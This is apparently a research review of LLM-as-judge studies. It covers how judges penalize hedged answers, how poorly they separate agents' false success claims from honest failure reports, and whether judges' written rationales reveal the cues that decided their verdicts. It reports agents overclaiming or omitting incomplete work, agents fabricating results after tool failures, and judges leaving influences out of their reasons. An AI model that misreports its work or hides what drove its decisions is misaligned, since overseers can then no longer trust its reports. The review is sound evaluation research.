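Giving reasons doesn't prevent AI judges from penalizing admitted uncertainty. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had seven language models give reasoning along with their scores for job interviews in which the candidate gave the same answers either directly or with phrases such as "I think" and "it seems". Hedged answers averaged 2.61 on a five-point scale and confident ones 3.28, and all seven models scored the hedged version lower.

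The models' stated reasons did little to explain the difference. The models cited a lack of detail in 60 of 66 hedged interviews, but also in 53 of 66 confident ones, although the two versions had the same content. Kharchenko and colleagues did not run the models without reasoning, so the penalty might have been larger or smaller without it. An interviewer may also have some reason to care how a candidate sounds. But interview answers have no answer key or calculation to check, and EMBER's results suggest that the penalty should be hardest to remove in such cases.

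*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) suggests that a more elaborate rationale can make matters worse. Making one of two candidate texts more assertive swayed judges with a structured chain-of-thought prompt more than judges with a baseline prompt.

Newer models are not clearly less biased overall, either. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests on judges from different years and counted how many verdicts changed beyond what chance would produce. The median 2026 judge changed 9.7 verdicts in 100, and GPT-4o changed 8.7. These figures combine many kinds of bias, so a newer judge could still penalize admitted uncertainty less than GPT-4o did. But they give no reason to assume that the penalty disappeared as models improved.

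## Can a reasoning judge tell an honest failure report from a false claim of success?

Judges are bad at telling honest failure reports from false claims of success when they have only the agent's log, and limited evidence suggests that reasoning doesn't help much. In the most direct experiment, five judges could barely tell false claims of success from true ones, and prompting them to go through the log step by step made almost no difference. Judges seem to do far better when a program has already established what happened and they only have to compare the agent's report with its findings.

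### How Advani sorted the runs

The 1,730 failed runs that Advani sorted by wording were among 9,876 runs on the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The agents came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. After each run, a program checks whether the simulated system is in the state the task requires. The other 8,146 runs passed this check.

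The program doesn't check what the agent told the customer, so Advani searched the closing messages for two lists of phrases. "Successfully", "has been", "all set" or a refund with a dollar amount counted as a claim of success. "I cannot", "unable to process", an apology or a transfer to a human counted as an honest failure. If a message matched both lists or neither, he labeled it ambiguous. Human review of 200 labeled runs confirmed 91.5% of the labels.

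These labels are rougher than the kettle example suggests. The honest list includes "Shall I proceed?", which isn't an admission of failure. The search also doesn't check whether the agent's statement was false. If an agent moves a booking to the wrong flight and writes "Your booking has been updated", the run fails and gets the label "false success", although the sentence is true. A judge has to notice the wrong flight to catch that failure, because the log contains no failed update.

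Advani's second set of runs avoids labels based on wording. In AppWorld, agents send commands, known as API calls, to simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. At the end, some agents record "success" or "fail" in a database. Advani compared that entry with the results of the benchmark's own tests and found 1,425 false successes and 454 honest failures. He used only two of the four agent designs, because the other two recorded success every time they finished.

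### Five judges and their prompts

Three of the judges were ordinary models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The other two, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, reason before they answer. Each judge read about 300 tau2-bench runs, split roughly evenly among false successes, true successes and honest failures. For each run, it said whether the agent had completed the task and gave a confidence from 0 to 1. Advani converted the reply into a score for how likely the judge thought failure was:

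failure score = 1 − confidence, if the judge says the task was completed

failure score = confidence, if the judge says it was not

If a judge labels a run "completed" with a confidence of 0.9, the run's failure score is 0.1. AUROC here is the probability that a random false success gets a higher failure score than a random true success, so guessing gives 0.5.

The plain prompt showed the whole run and asked whether the agent had completed the task. The checklist prompt also told the judge to verify five things, such as whether the tool results showed errors. The step-by-step prompt told the judge to go through the run turn by turn before assessing it. Another prompt left out the agent's closing message, and a fifth left out everything the agent wrote. The last added the benchmark's task specification, which gave the customer's situation, the actions the agent should have taken and the criteria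 for success.

| Judge | Plain | Step by step | Checklist | Closing message hidden | All agent text hidden | Specification added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.590 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.500 | 0.538 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.535 | 0.517 | 0.551 | 0.545 | – |
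| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.513 | 0.522 | 0.554 | 0.550 | – |

None of these figures exceeds 0.65, and no judge scored above that when Advani tried a shorter question or a warning that agents sometimes claim to have finished work they haven't done.

### What the experiment shows about reasoning

The step-by-step prompt lowered the AUROC of three judges and raised it for two, for an average change of −0.01. With about 200 runs in each comparison, sampling error can easily move an AUROC near 0.5 by 0.04, so none of the individual changes is strong evidence of an effect. Hiding the closing message raised the average by 0.03, which is also small. These comparisons would have shown a benefit large enough to make the judges reliable, but they might have missed a modest one.

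The step-by-step prompt may not have made the ordinary judges write any reasoning. According to the appendix, every judge got a general instruction to output one line containing its verdict and confidence, followed by "Do not include any other text." The step-by-step prompt then asked for the verdict "after your analysis". A judge can't obey both instructions, and the paper doesn't report which one they followed. If they followed the general one, GPT-4o, Sonnet and Llama gave immediate verdicts with or without the step-by-step prompt.

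DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini reason before the visible reply, so the conflict matters less for them. But they also reason under the plain prompt, so the step-by-step prompt could change only how they reasoned. Comparing them with the ordinary judges avoids this problem. Under the plain prompt, the two reasoning models average 0.526 and the three ordinary ones 0.531. The reasoning models' best results under any prompt are 0.573 and 0.554, and Sonnet's is 0.640. But the models differ in much more than reasoning. Both reasoning models are older than Sonnet 4.5, and all five judges are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

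So the experiment gives no sign that reasoning solves the problem, but it doesn't rule out that the same judge would do somewhat better with reasoning than without. It comes from a single-author workshop paper, and no one seems to have repeated it with a judge whose reasoning can be switched on and off.

### Honest failures get worse scores

Advani also compared the judges' scores for false successes and honest failures. The AUROC, here the probability that a false success gets a higher failure score than an honest failure, ranged from 0.18 to 0.30 across all 25 combinations of the five judges and the five prompts that didn't include the specification. So the judges gave the honest failure the higher failure score in 70% to 82% of pairs. For GPT-4o, Sonnet and Llama, runs that admitted failure had failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher on average than runs that claimed success. If a developer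 used one minus the failure score as a reward, admitting failure would lower an agent's reward by about 0.3.

Advani describes the judges as anti-correlated with the truth, which is too harsh. Both kinds of run failed, and the judges had to assess completion, not honesty. An agent's admission is good evidence that it failed, so a judge can reasonably be more certain about those runs. Suppose a judge gives a failure score of 1 to every honest failure and to half of the false successes, and 0 to the other half. Its AUROC on this comparison would be 0.25, even though it never treats an honest report unfairly. If it also gave every true success a 0, its AUROC for separating false successes from true ones would be 0.75. Advani's judges, which noticed failure mainly when the agent admitted it, scored far below that.

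The confident closing messages that Advani blames can't be the whole explanation. Among the 25 combinations, the AUROC was 0.30 or lower even with prompts that hid the closing message or everything the agent wrote. Something else in the record must have made the honest failures look less complete, perhaps more visible errors or fewer actions that changed anything.

A small test in the appendix isolates the effect of wording. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures to sound like confident reports of success, while the tool calls and outcomes stayed the same. In one case, "I'm unable to process this refund as it requires manual approval" became "Your refund has been processed and approved successfully." As judges, GPT-4o and Sonnet each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 runs whose original messages explicitly admitted failure.

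This test resembles the kettle example, and its result is less bleak than the AUROC figures. In about a quarter of cases, an agent could have gained a better verdict just by lying, while in the rest a confident false message didn't change the verdict. If each changed verdict moved the failure score by about 0.8, the average gap would be about 0.2, so wording could account for a good part of the 0.27 to 0.36 gap. Advani didn't run this test on DeepSeek-R1 or o3-mini, so the results don't show whether reasoning protects a judge from the rewritten message.

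In the AppWorld test, Advani gave GPT-4o, Sonnet and Llama a list of API calls from 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, and asked whether the agent had completed its task. The agent had failed in all 200 runs, so a perfect judge would answer "no" every time and get an AUROC of 0.5. The best AUROC of 0.54 therefore doesn't show that the judges failed, although Advani counts it as another failure. Sonnet's AUROCs of 0.27 to 0.37 do show that it thought the false successes looked more complete. The prompts asked only for a verdict and a confidence level, so the results don't show how reasoning affects a judge's verdicts.

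### Was the evidence in the log?

A judge can miss a false claim of success because it lacks the evidence or because it overlooks evidence it has. Advani favors the second explanation, partly because a simple classifier did much better with the same kind of record. He trained the classifier on words and pairs of words from labeled runs, and it separated false from true successes with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks that weren't in its training data.

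A classifier can recognize that a run's wording resembles earlier failures without detecting what went wrong, so its advantage over the judges doesn't show that the log contained proof of failure. When Advani trained such classifiers on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC averaged between 0.66 and 0.70, not far above Sonnet's best result. Most of the classifier's advantage therefore came from patterns specific to a domain, which the judges had no chance to learn.

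His comparison of how many false successes each method catches exaggerates the difference further. He reports that reviewing the 10% of runs with the highest scores would catch 72% of false successes with the classifier and only 13% with Sonnet. But the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs the classifier scored and about 45% of the runs Sonnet scored. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch only about 22% of them.

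Giving judges the full task specification may have helped two of the three a little, but it didn't make any of them reliable. Compared with the plain prompt, Sonnet gained 0.056, GPT-4o gained 0.041 and Llama stayed the same. Advani's other argument is that judges did no better with the specification, and he concludes that they have the information but don't use it. He compares Sonnet's 0.632 with the specification to its 0.640 with the closing message hidden, but the right comparison is the plain prompt, because that is what the specification was added to.

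A list of required actions specifies what should have happened, but the judge still has to find each action in a long record, check its details and notice what is missing. Careful reasoning should help with this, but Advani didn't combine the specification with the step-by-step prompt or give it to either reasoning model, so the most promising combination remains untested. The judges may also have read an incomplete record. Advani's classifiers read tool results cut off after 300 characters, and the paper doesn't say whether the judges did too.

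### Judges that can gather evidence

Reasoning can't make up for a missing log. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), two judges audited customer-support agents, and both had to write out their reasoning. One saw every step the agent took, and the other saw only the agent's goal and final answer. The second judge was told to report a fault only if the answer itself gave a reason to, but it still had a false-alarm rate of 33%.

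Another option is to let the judge check the agent's work itself. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AJ-Bench* with 516 runs of tasks such as searching the web, editing files and changing database records. For the file and database tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state and gave the judge tools to inspect it. In the kettle case, such a judge could query the refund records instead of relying on what the agent had looked up.

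Judges with tools scored an average of 0.13 higher in F1 than judges that only read the record of the run. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of positive cases it finds. The average for judges with tools was still only 0.72 out of 1. The gain might not come entirely from better evidence, since a judge that uses tools also takes more steps and has more chances to reconsider. The labels record whether the agent succeeded, so the result shows that judges got better at checking work, but not that they gave honest reports more credit.

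In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune*, a judge checks a text-editing task thoroughly, opening the finished files and confirming that the output matches the expected file byte for byte. But the paper is about confirmation bias in judges with this kind of access, so a judge that can check the work may still weigh what it finds unfairly.

### When a program establishes the facts first

Judges do best when they don't have to work out what the agent did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review collections of 100 to 519 files. A program searched the tool results and listed each file from which the agent had received at least one distinctive line. Claude Opus 4.8, set to high reasoning effort, then read the agent's report alongside this list. If the review was incomplete, it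 decided whether the report admitted the gap, left it out or claimed full coverage.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 mathematical proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. In another, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, which was true, but it didn't disclose that it had left 85 of them unopened. The judge classified the first report as an overclaim and the second as an omission. Of 774 incomplete reviews, it classified 53% as overclaiming, 28% as omitting the gap and 20% as admitting it.

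Smyth and colleagues had the judge assess each of these reviews eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a misleading report overclaimed or merely omitted something. A consistent verdict could still be wrong, however. The study also didn't test the judge with reasoning switched off, so it can't show how much the high reasoning effort contributed.

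The same study shows why judges need a separate criterion for honesty. Reviews that admitted they were incomplete missed 77% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 58% for reviews that falsely claimed full coverage and 32% for reviews that did touch every file. A judge that scored reviews only by the number of defects found would be right, by that criterion, to rank the reviews that made false claims above the candid ones on average.

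In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) don't let a language model make the initial decision about whether a claim is false, and they cite Advani's ceiling of 0.65 as a reason. Their system reruns the benchmark's grading program on the agent's saved output and uses text patterns to check whether the final message claims success. It records a false claim if the message claims success and the grading program confirms failure. Across 97 professional tasks, the number of false claims ranged from 17 for Claude Opus 5 to 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

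A judge, GPT-5.5, sees the agent's words together with the verified outcome only after this step. It can dismiss a claim that doesn't really contradict the outcome, and it rates the rest as hard or soft. A hard claim presents work as verified despite a concrete defect, while a soft one overstates the result without such a defect. GPT-5.5's ratings closely matched those of human annotators, with an F1 of 0.97 on Sonnet 4.6's claims and 0.96 on GPT-5.6 Sol's. The GPT-5.6 Sol figure means little, because 38 of that model's 40 false claims were hard and a judge that always answered "hard" would have done about as well. The Sonnet figure is better evidence that the judge could tell hard claims from soft ones, because Sonnet's claims were split almost evenly.

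Some false reports sound candid, and a judge needs particular facts to recognize them. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave agents tools that always returned unusable results, such as a bank balance of "#Zx!!". An agent could honestly report that the balance was unreadable, or it could make one up. It could also falsely claim a limit by writing, "I am not able to access account balances," when the tool exists to look them up. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, therefore received a description of what the tool could do and its actual output. In a validation sample of 30 responses, the judge identified all ten fabrications. It agreed with the human labels on 94.4% of the responses to questions that the tool was meant to answer, which must be 17 of 18 given the sample size.

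Advani's own label check supports the same conclusion. He gave GPT-5 the 200 failed runs that people had checked, along with definitions of false success and honest failure, and it agreed with the human labels 83.5% of the time. Because all of these runs had failed, GPT-5 could sort most of them by reading the closing message. He also asked it about the agent's report rather than whether the task was complete.

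### Reasoning or evidence?

These comparisons suggest that judges fail mostly at establishing what happened, and have less trouble comparing a report with facts they already have. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the studies used different tasks, models and measures. A judge that receives a verified outcome also has a much easier job than one that reads only a log. Its success shows that it can recognize a false claim once it knows the facts, which is enough to apply an honesty rubric but not to find the failure on its own.

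The benefit of reasoning probably depends on how the failure appears in the log. In the kettle example, the log shows that the refund request returned an error, so even a judge that gives its verdict at once might notice. If the agent broke a company rule that the judge has never seen, the judge can't discover this by reasoning. Reasoning can help most when the judge has to infer the failure from evidence in the log.

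Sethi and colleagues found that agents have trouble with this kind of inference. With a typical deployment prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash never gave a dishonest report when the tool returned an explicit error. When the tool returned "ok" but blacked out the requested value, 45% of the responses were dishonest. A judge reading the same log could make the same mistake by treating the "ok" as proof that the lookup worked. Nobody seems to have tested whether reasoning prevents this.

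The file reviews would make a good test because the program's list gives the right answer for each one. Researchers could give a judge the full transcript without the list, switch its reasoning on and off, and count how often it recognizes a false claim of full coverage. Repeating the test with the list included would separate the benefit of reasoning from the benefit of verified facts. If reasoning helps only when the list is missing, it helps by finding the evidence.

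For now, a developer who wants to reward candor about work has good reason to let a program check the outcome wherever possible and ask the judge only whether the report matches. But Sediqin and colleagues could not re-run the grader for 11 of their 108 tasks, even though the benchmark they used was designed for automatic grading. For work such as research or advice, there may be no program that can check the outcome, and the judge has to find the evidence itself.

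## Do a judge's written reasons show what decided its verdict?

A judge's written reasons are a poor guide to what decided its verdict. When researchers attach irrelevant labels to answers, judges often choose differently depending on the labels, then give reasons that never mention them. But in the main experiments of this kind, the judges explained their choices afterwards, so the results are weak evidence about judges that reason first. A better test for those judges would be to change the reasoning and check whether the verdict changes too. No one seems to have published such a test of a judge's own reasoning, although several experiments come close.

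### How to test a rationale

A rationale is faithful if it reports what determined the verdict. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they add a cue to the prompt. They attach a label to each of two answers, record the judge's verdict and rationale, then swap the labels and ask again. If the verdict changes more often than random variation would explain, the labels must be the cause, because nothing else in the prompt changed, and a faithful rationale would mention them.

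Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair labeled as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025. It then compares the same pairs with the labels swapped. In 65 pairs it chooses the same answer both times. In 30 pairs it chooses whichever answer is labeled 2025, and in 5 pairs whichever is labeled 1950, so its verdict switch rate is 35%. If 4 of its 200 rationales mention a date, its acknowledgment rate is 2%.

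The date changed the verdict in 35 of the 100 pairs. A faithful judge should mention the date in both rationales for each of those pairs, which would make its acknowledgment rate at least 35%. It would not need to mention the date in the other 65 pairs, where the date made no difference. An acknowledgment rate well below the switch rate therefore shows that some rationales left out a deciding factor.

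Some researchers report a net shift instead of a switch rate. In this example, the judge favors the newer date in 30 pairs and the older date in 5, so an answer wins 25 percentage points more often with the newer date than with the older one.

### Labels that judges follow without mentioning

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5 (questions and answers from Reddit) and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench (a creative-writing benchmark). The labels gave either a date (1950 or 2025) or a source (human, expert, language model or unknown).

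On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one, a shift of 30 points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. On the stories, the shifts were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini. Source labels shifted choices by 3 to 22 points. The judges most favored answers attributed to experts, followed by other humans, language models and unknown sources. They never mentioned a label in their rationales, and explained their choices by qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

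*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. GPT-4o's shifts for dates are the same in both papers, so the second probably extends the first rather than independently replicating it. The table shows the results on the stories for the two kinds of label with the largest effects, as shifts in percentage points toward the newer date or the educated author.

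| Judge | Date: net shift | Date: rationales citing it | Education: net shift | Education: rationales citing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

The title *The Judge Who Never Admits* is too strong, because two judges often cited the labels on ELI5. Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its rationales and Qwen in 57%, and they mentioned education in 58% and 76%. The date shifted their verdicts by a net 37 and 32 points, so they may have mentioned it in most of the cases where it mattered. On the stories, both judges rarely mentioned the date, although it still shifted their verdicts by about 30 points. Averaged over all judges and labels, the acknowledgment rate fell from 10% on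 ELI5 to 2% on the stories, while the size of the shift rose from 18 to 23 points.

Mentioning a label doesn't prove it had an influence, either. On ELI5, Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its rationales and Gemma in 25%, but their net shifts were −3 and 0 points. Either the changes in each direction canceled out, or the judges brought up a label that made no difference. Gender labels produced almost no shift and no mentions, so the rationales seem to have been accurate in leaving gender out.

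Dates and expert endorsements can be real evidence. A scientific explanation from 1950, for example, could be out of date. When these labels influence a verdict, the main fault is leaving that influence out of the rationale. Preferring a story because its author is educated is harder to defend.

Authority cues still sway newer judges. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, the median 2026 judge kept its verdict 78% of the time after the researchers added an authority cue, compared with 96% when they repeated the original prompt. These figures don't measure whether the judges mentioned the cue in their reasons, so newer judges might acknowledge such cues more often than GPT-4o did.

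### The judges chose first and explained afterwards

In both of these experiments, the judges had to give their choice in the first field of the reply and a brief reason in the second. A language model writes its reply in order, so the reason could not have affected the choice. The judges were in effect direct-scoring judges that added an explanation afterwards, although the papers discuss these explanations as chain of thought. Gemini 2.5 Flash might be an exception, because it can think before its visible reply, but Marioriyad and colleagues don't report whether it did.

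Models can write an explanation for a choice they didn't make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked fifteen judges to choose between two chatbot answers and give their reasons, then congratulated them on preferring the answer they had rejected and asked why it was better. Nine judges accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. In one trial, DeepSeek-V3 called answer A "unhelpful and repetitive," then praised it as focused and clear after Wu told it that it had chosen A.

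People do this too, and in Wu's study they did it more often. Wu had 50 participants choose between answers, and in 200 trials showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They didn't notice the swap in 91% of those trials. One participant defended a swapped answer as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

Wu also repeated the test with judges that had originally given their choice without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. The acceptance rate rose significantly for four of the fifteen judges and fell for one, while six judges almost never accepted the statement in either version. So for some judges, written reasons affect what they write later. But this experiment tests how a judge defends an earlier choice, so it can't show whether reasons influence the choice itself.

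### Writing the reasons first is not enough

Research on language models in general shows that reasons can be incomplete even when they come before the answer. Marioriyad and colleagues cite two examples. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased models toward particular answers, and the models' step-by-step explanations justified those answers without mentioning the bias. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to questions. Reasoning models often followed the hints, but their reasoning rarely mentioned them.

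Training may encourage models to hide what influenced their answers, because some judges prefer responses that do. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compares pairs of responses that reach the same answer, one of which admits that a cue affected it. GPT-4o, acting as a reward model, penalized this candor, giving the higher score to the response without the admission 63% to 71% of the time, depending on which model had written the responses. Some of the cues came with instructions that could justify marking down the admission, but the preference was also strong for two cues without such instructions.

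A rationale that fits its verdict is only weak evidence that the verdict is right. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), twelve judges compared answers in seven languages, with and without writing a rationale before each verdict. Asking for rationales didn't consistently improve agreement with human preferences. The judges also wrote rationales that supported their verdicts when people had preferred the other answer.

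### What an omission leaves open

If a label changed the verdict and the rationale doesn't mention it, the rationale is incomplete, but the rest of it may still have affected the verdict. Suppose a judge makes 40 errors in 100 comparisons without reasoning and 15 with it, and a label causes 10 of those 15. The reasoning has still prevented 25 errors, even if the judge never mentions the label. Jayarao and colleagues similarly found that thinking made their judges more accurate and less sensitive to most cues, but not immune to them.

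A judge can also check the facts correctly and still give a biased verdict. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune*, a judge with access to a database confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows to a new system. With no cue, it scored the run 0.99. After a false warning from a supposed expert, it confirmed the same 200 rows but deferred to the expert, scored the run 0.70 and failed it.

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, found the same kind of gap in judges that check factual claims. The judges could call a claim supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking evidence. In one condition, they listed the evidence on each side, then gave a verdict with the list in front of them. Xu looked at claims that the dataset labels as conflicting but that a judge called supported or refuted. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 had each listed evidence against their own verdict in about two thirds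 of these cases. For two open models, the shares were 47% and 35%.

Some of those verdicts may have been reasonable. One claim in the dataset is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a caution about long use of N95 masks by patients with lung disease. A judge could list the caution and still sensibly reject the general claim. Xu also had no independent check of the dataset's labels. Even so, the lists show that writing down contrary evidence doesn't guarantee a change in the verdict.

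A 1950 label might also make a judge look harder for flaws in the older answer, and those flaws, once written down, might decide the verdict. The label would then have affected the verdict through the rationale, even though the rationale didn't mention it.

### Changing the reasoning and watching the verdict

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to intervene on the reasoning. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* classifies tests of whether a model mentions a cue as narrow. It lists them alongside tests that cut the reasoning short or alter it to see whether the answer changes.

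*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a truncation test that splits a game-playing model's reasoning into sentences and asks for a decision after each one. The paper cites earlier findings that reasoning models settle on a decision early and that the text after that point has little effect. With the refund messages, a researcher could ask the judge for a verdict before it writes anything, again after "The message is clear and polite", and again after "The log shows that the refund request failed." If the judge prefers the false message at first and switches after the sentence about the log, that sentence probably mattered. If its preference never changes, the reasoning probably only justified a verdict the judge had already reached.

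*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), a study of legal verdicts, measures whether a model's decision settles before the model first names the relevant law. A researcher could similarly check whether a judge's verdict settles before the judge first mentions the failed refund.

Researchers can also move rationales from one condition to another. Suppose a judge that reasons first chooses answer 1 in 72% of comparisons when that answer has a 2025 label and in 42% when it has a 1950 label. A researcher takes the rationales from the 2025 condition, inserts them into prompts where answer 1 has the 1950 label, and asks only for the verdict. If the judge still chooses answer 1 in 70% of cases, the rationales account for 28 of the 30 points of bias. If it does so in only 45%, they account for 3 points, and the label affects the verdict mainly in some other way. Rationales that never mention the date would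 suit this test well because they would not contradict the new labels.

The closest results for judges are partial:

- Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that judges sometimes start a reply with one choice and reason their way to the other, on 0% to 5.5% of pairs. Reasoning can therefore overturn a verdict that the judge has already written. It might change more verdicts when the judge hasn't yet committed itself.
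- In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Korean customer-support dialogues, asking for a rationale before the verdict raised agreement between judges from different companies. It rose from 0.55 to 0.64 with Korean rubrics and from 0.71 to 0.78 with English ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Writing a rationale evidently changed some verdicts, but judges can also agree because they share a mistake.
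- Xu measured the probability of the verdict word in 279 replies from gpt-oss-120b that gave reasoning first. It was never below 0.99998. By that point the reasoning had already stated or implied the verdict, so the probability can't show whether the model was leaning that way before it wrote the first sentence.

Researchers can also edit a judge's internal activations instead of its text. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports such edits on 41 judges. The edits first changed the verdict a median of 58% of the way through the network's layers. This helps locate where in a single step of computation a judge forms its choice, but it doesn't identify which written sentences affected that choice.

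Intervention tests have their own problems. *CRoS* (2026) inserted one sentence that revealed the answer into otherwise unchanged reasoning, and a standard truncation score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 depending only on the sentence's position. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to act, altering the reasoning had an effect mainly because it disrupted the expected format, and much less because it changed the content. A test on judges would therefore need a control that replaces the rationale with irrelevant text of the same length and layout. Otherwise, a judge might appear to depend on its reasons when it depends only on having some text there.

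### From labels to confident wording

The label experiments apply to candor only if confident wording can sway a judge as a label does and the judge would leave that influence out of its written reasons. The experiments on weakeners support the first assumption, but there is less evidence for the second.

Because tone is part of the answer, a judge can present a preference for confidence as ordinary criticism, writing "this response is clear and decisive" or "this response hedges too much." A judge that cites a label attached to the answer, such as a date or source, openly admits to using something other than quality. Judges might therefore mention confidence more often than labels without being any fairer to candor.

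The closest test involving tone is the interview study by Kharchenko and colleagues, in which the judges' stated reasons did little to explain why hedged answers scored lower. This suggests that judges can leave out the influence of tone too, at least when explaining scores for interview answers.

A judge may also barely detect a change in certainty. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, edited scientific claims to overstate their evidence. Some edits widened a claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more certain, for example by changing "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves." All seven judges were less sensitive to added certainty than to wider scope, by about 12 percentage points on average. If a judge fails to detect such a change entirely, a rationale that omits it is accurate, but the judge still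 can't reward an accurate hedge.

### What a rationale that praises honesty is worth

Suppose a judge prefers the candid refund message and praises its honesty in the rationale. Honesty may have decided the verdict, or the judge may have chosen the message because it was longer or came second, then mentioned honesty because the rubric does. Suppose these two kinds of case are equally common, and the judge praises honesty in 80% of cases where it decided the verdict and 50% of cases where something else did. The praise then raises the chance that honesty was decisive from 50% to only about 62%.

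Changing the facts and comparing the verdicts gives much better evidence of what decided a verdict than the judge's written reasons do. If a developer changes the log to show a successful refund, and the judge still chooses the apology and praises its honesty, it is rewarding the apology for sounding candid.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test that kept a medical conversation and a rubric criterion fixed but reversed whether the answer met the criterion. A judge that followed the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time, but the judge tested did so in only 37.7% of 493 pairs.

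Rationales are still useful for finding mistakes. If a judge writes that a refund went through when the log shows two errors, it has misread the log, whether or not the mistake affected its verdict. If the judge repeatedly criticizes "unnecessary hedging" in its rationales, the developer has good reason to test whether removing the hedge changes the score.

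## Can a judge be made to decide from its stated reasons?

A developer can make a judge score from notes it has already written, or train it to give reasons that match a reference. Both methods made judges less biased in tests, and scoring from notes almost removed the effect of confident wording in one experiment. But the notes and the reference reasons can themselves be biased. Neither method was designed for honesty rubrics, so whether they help judges reward candor is still mostly a guess.

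### Writing the evidence before the score

*Faithful or Fabricated?* compares three protocols for choosing between two summaries of a document. In the plain protocol, the judge gives a verdict and a short explanation. Structured chain of thought also requires it to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on both summaries under those four headings, citing a passage for each note, and may not choose a winner yet. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only those notes and without changing them, and the totals determine the verdict.

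The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the tests, the same language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases, so a good judge should usually have called a tie. Two people checked 100 of the 1,000 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties.

The judges saw the same texts under five conditions:

- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: labels credit one summary to a language model and the other to a traditional summarizing program.
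- Flip: the two labels trade places.
- Placebo: the summaries carry credible-looking badges that contain no information.
- Reveal-after: the judge gives a verdict with the swapped labels, then sees the original labels and judges again.

When a language model wrote both summaries, even the "truth" labels were half wrong. The test still works because the texts stayed the same, so only the labels could have changed the verdicts.

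The main measure is the shift toward whichever summary a cue favors:

shift = share of verdicts for that summary with the cue − share without it (or 0 if negative)

A related measure, outcome anchoring, divides this shift by the total increase across the verdicts that became more common. Suppose a judge chooses each summary 10% of the time and calls a tie 80% of the time. After a cue, it chooses the favored summary 18% of the time and the other 12%. The shift is 8 points, and outcome anchoring is 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8.

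The study measures changes in the explanation only for pairs where the verdict stayed the same. It converts the old and new explanations into vectors that represent their meaning and calculates (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. It also counts explanations whose wording matches the cue, such as those that praise an assertive summary for its precision.

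The table gives averages for the five judges, calculated from the published results.

| Result | Plain verdict | Structured chain of thought | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties without labels | 0% | 76% | 89% |
| Chose summary 1 without labels | 51% | 14% | 5% |
| Chose summary 1 when its label credited a language model | 92% | 79% | 6% |
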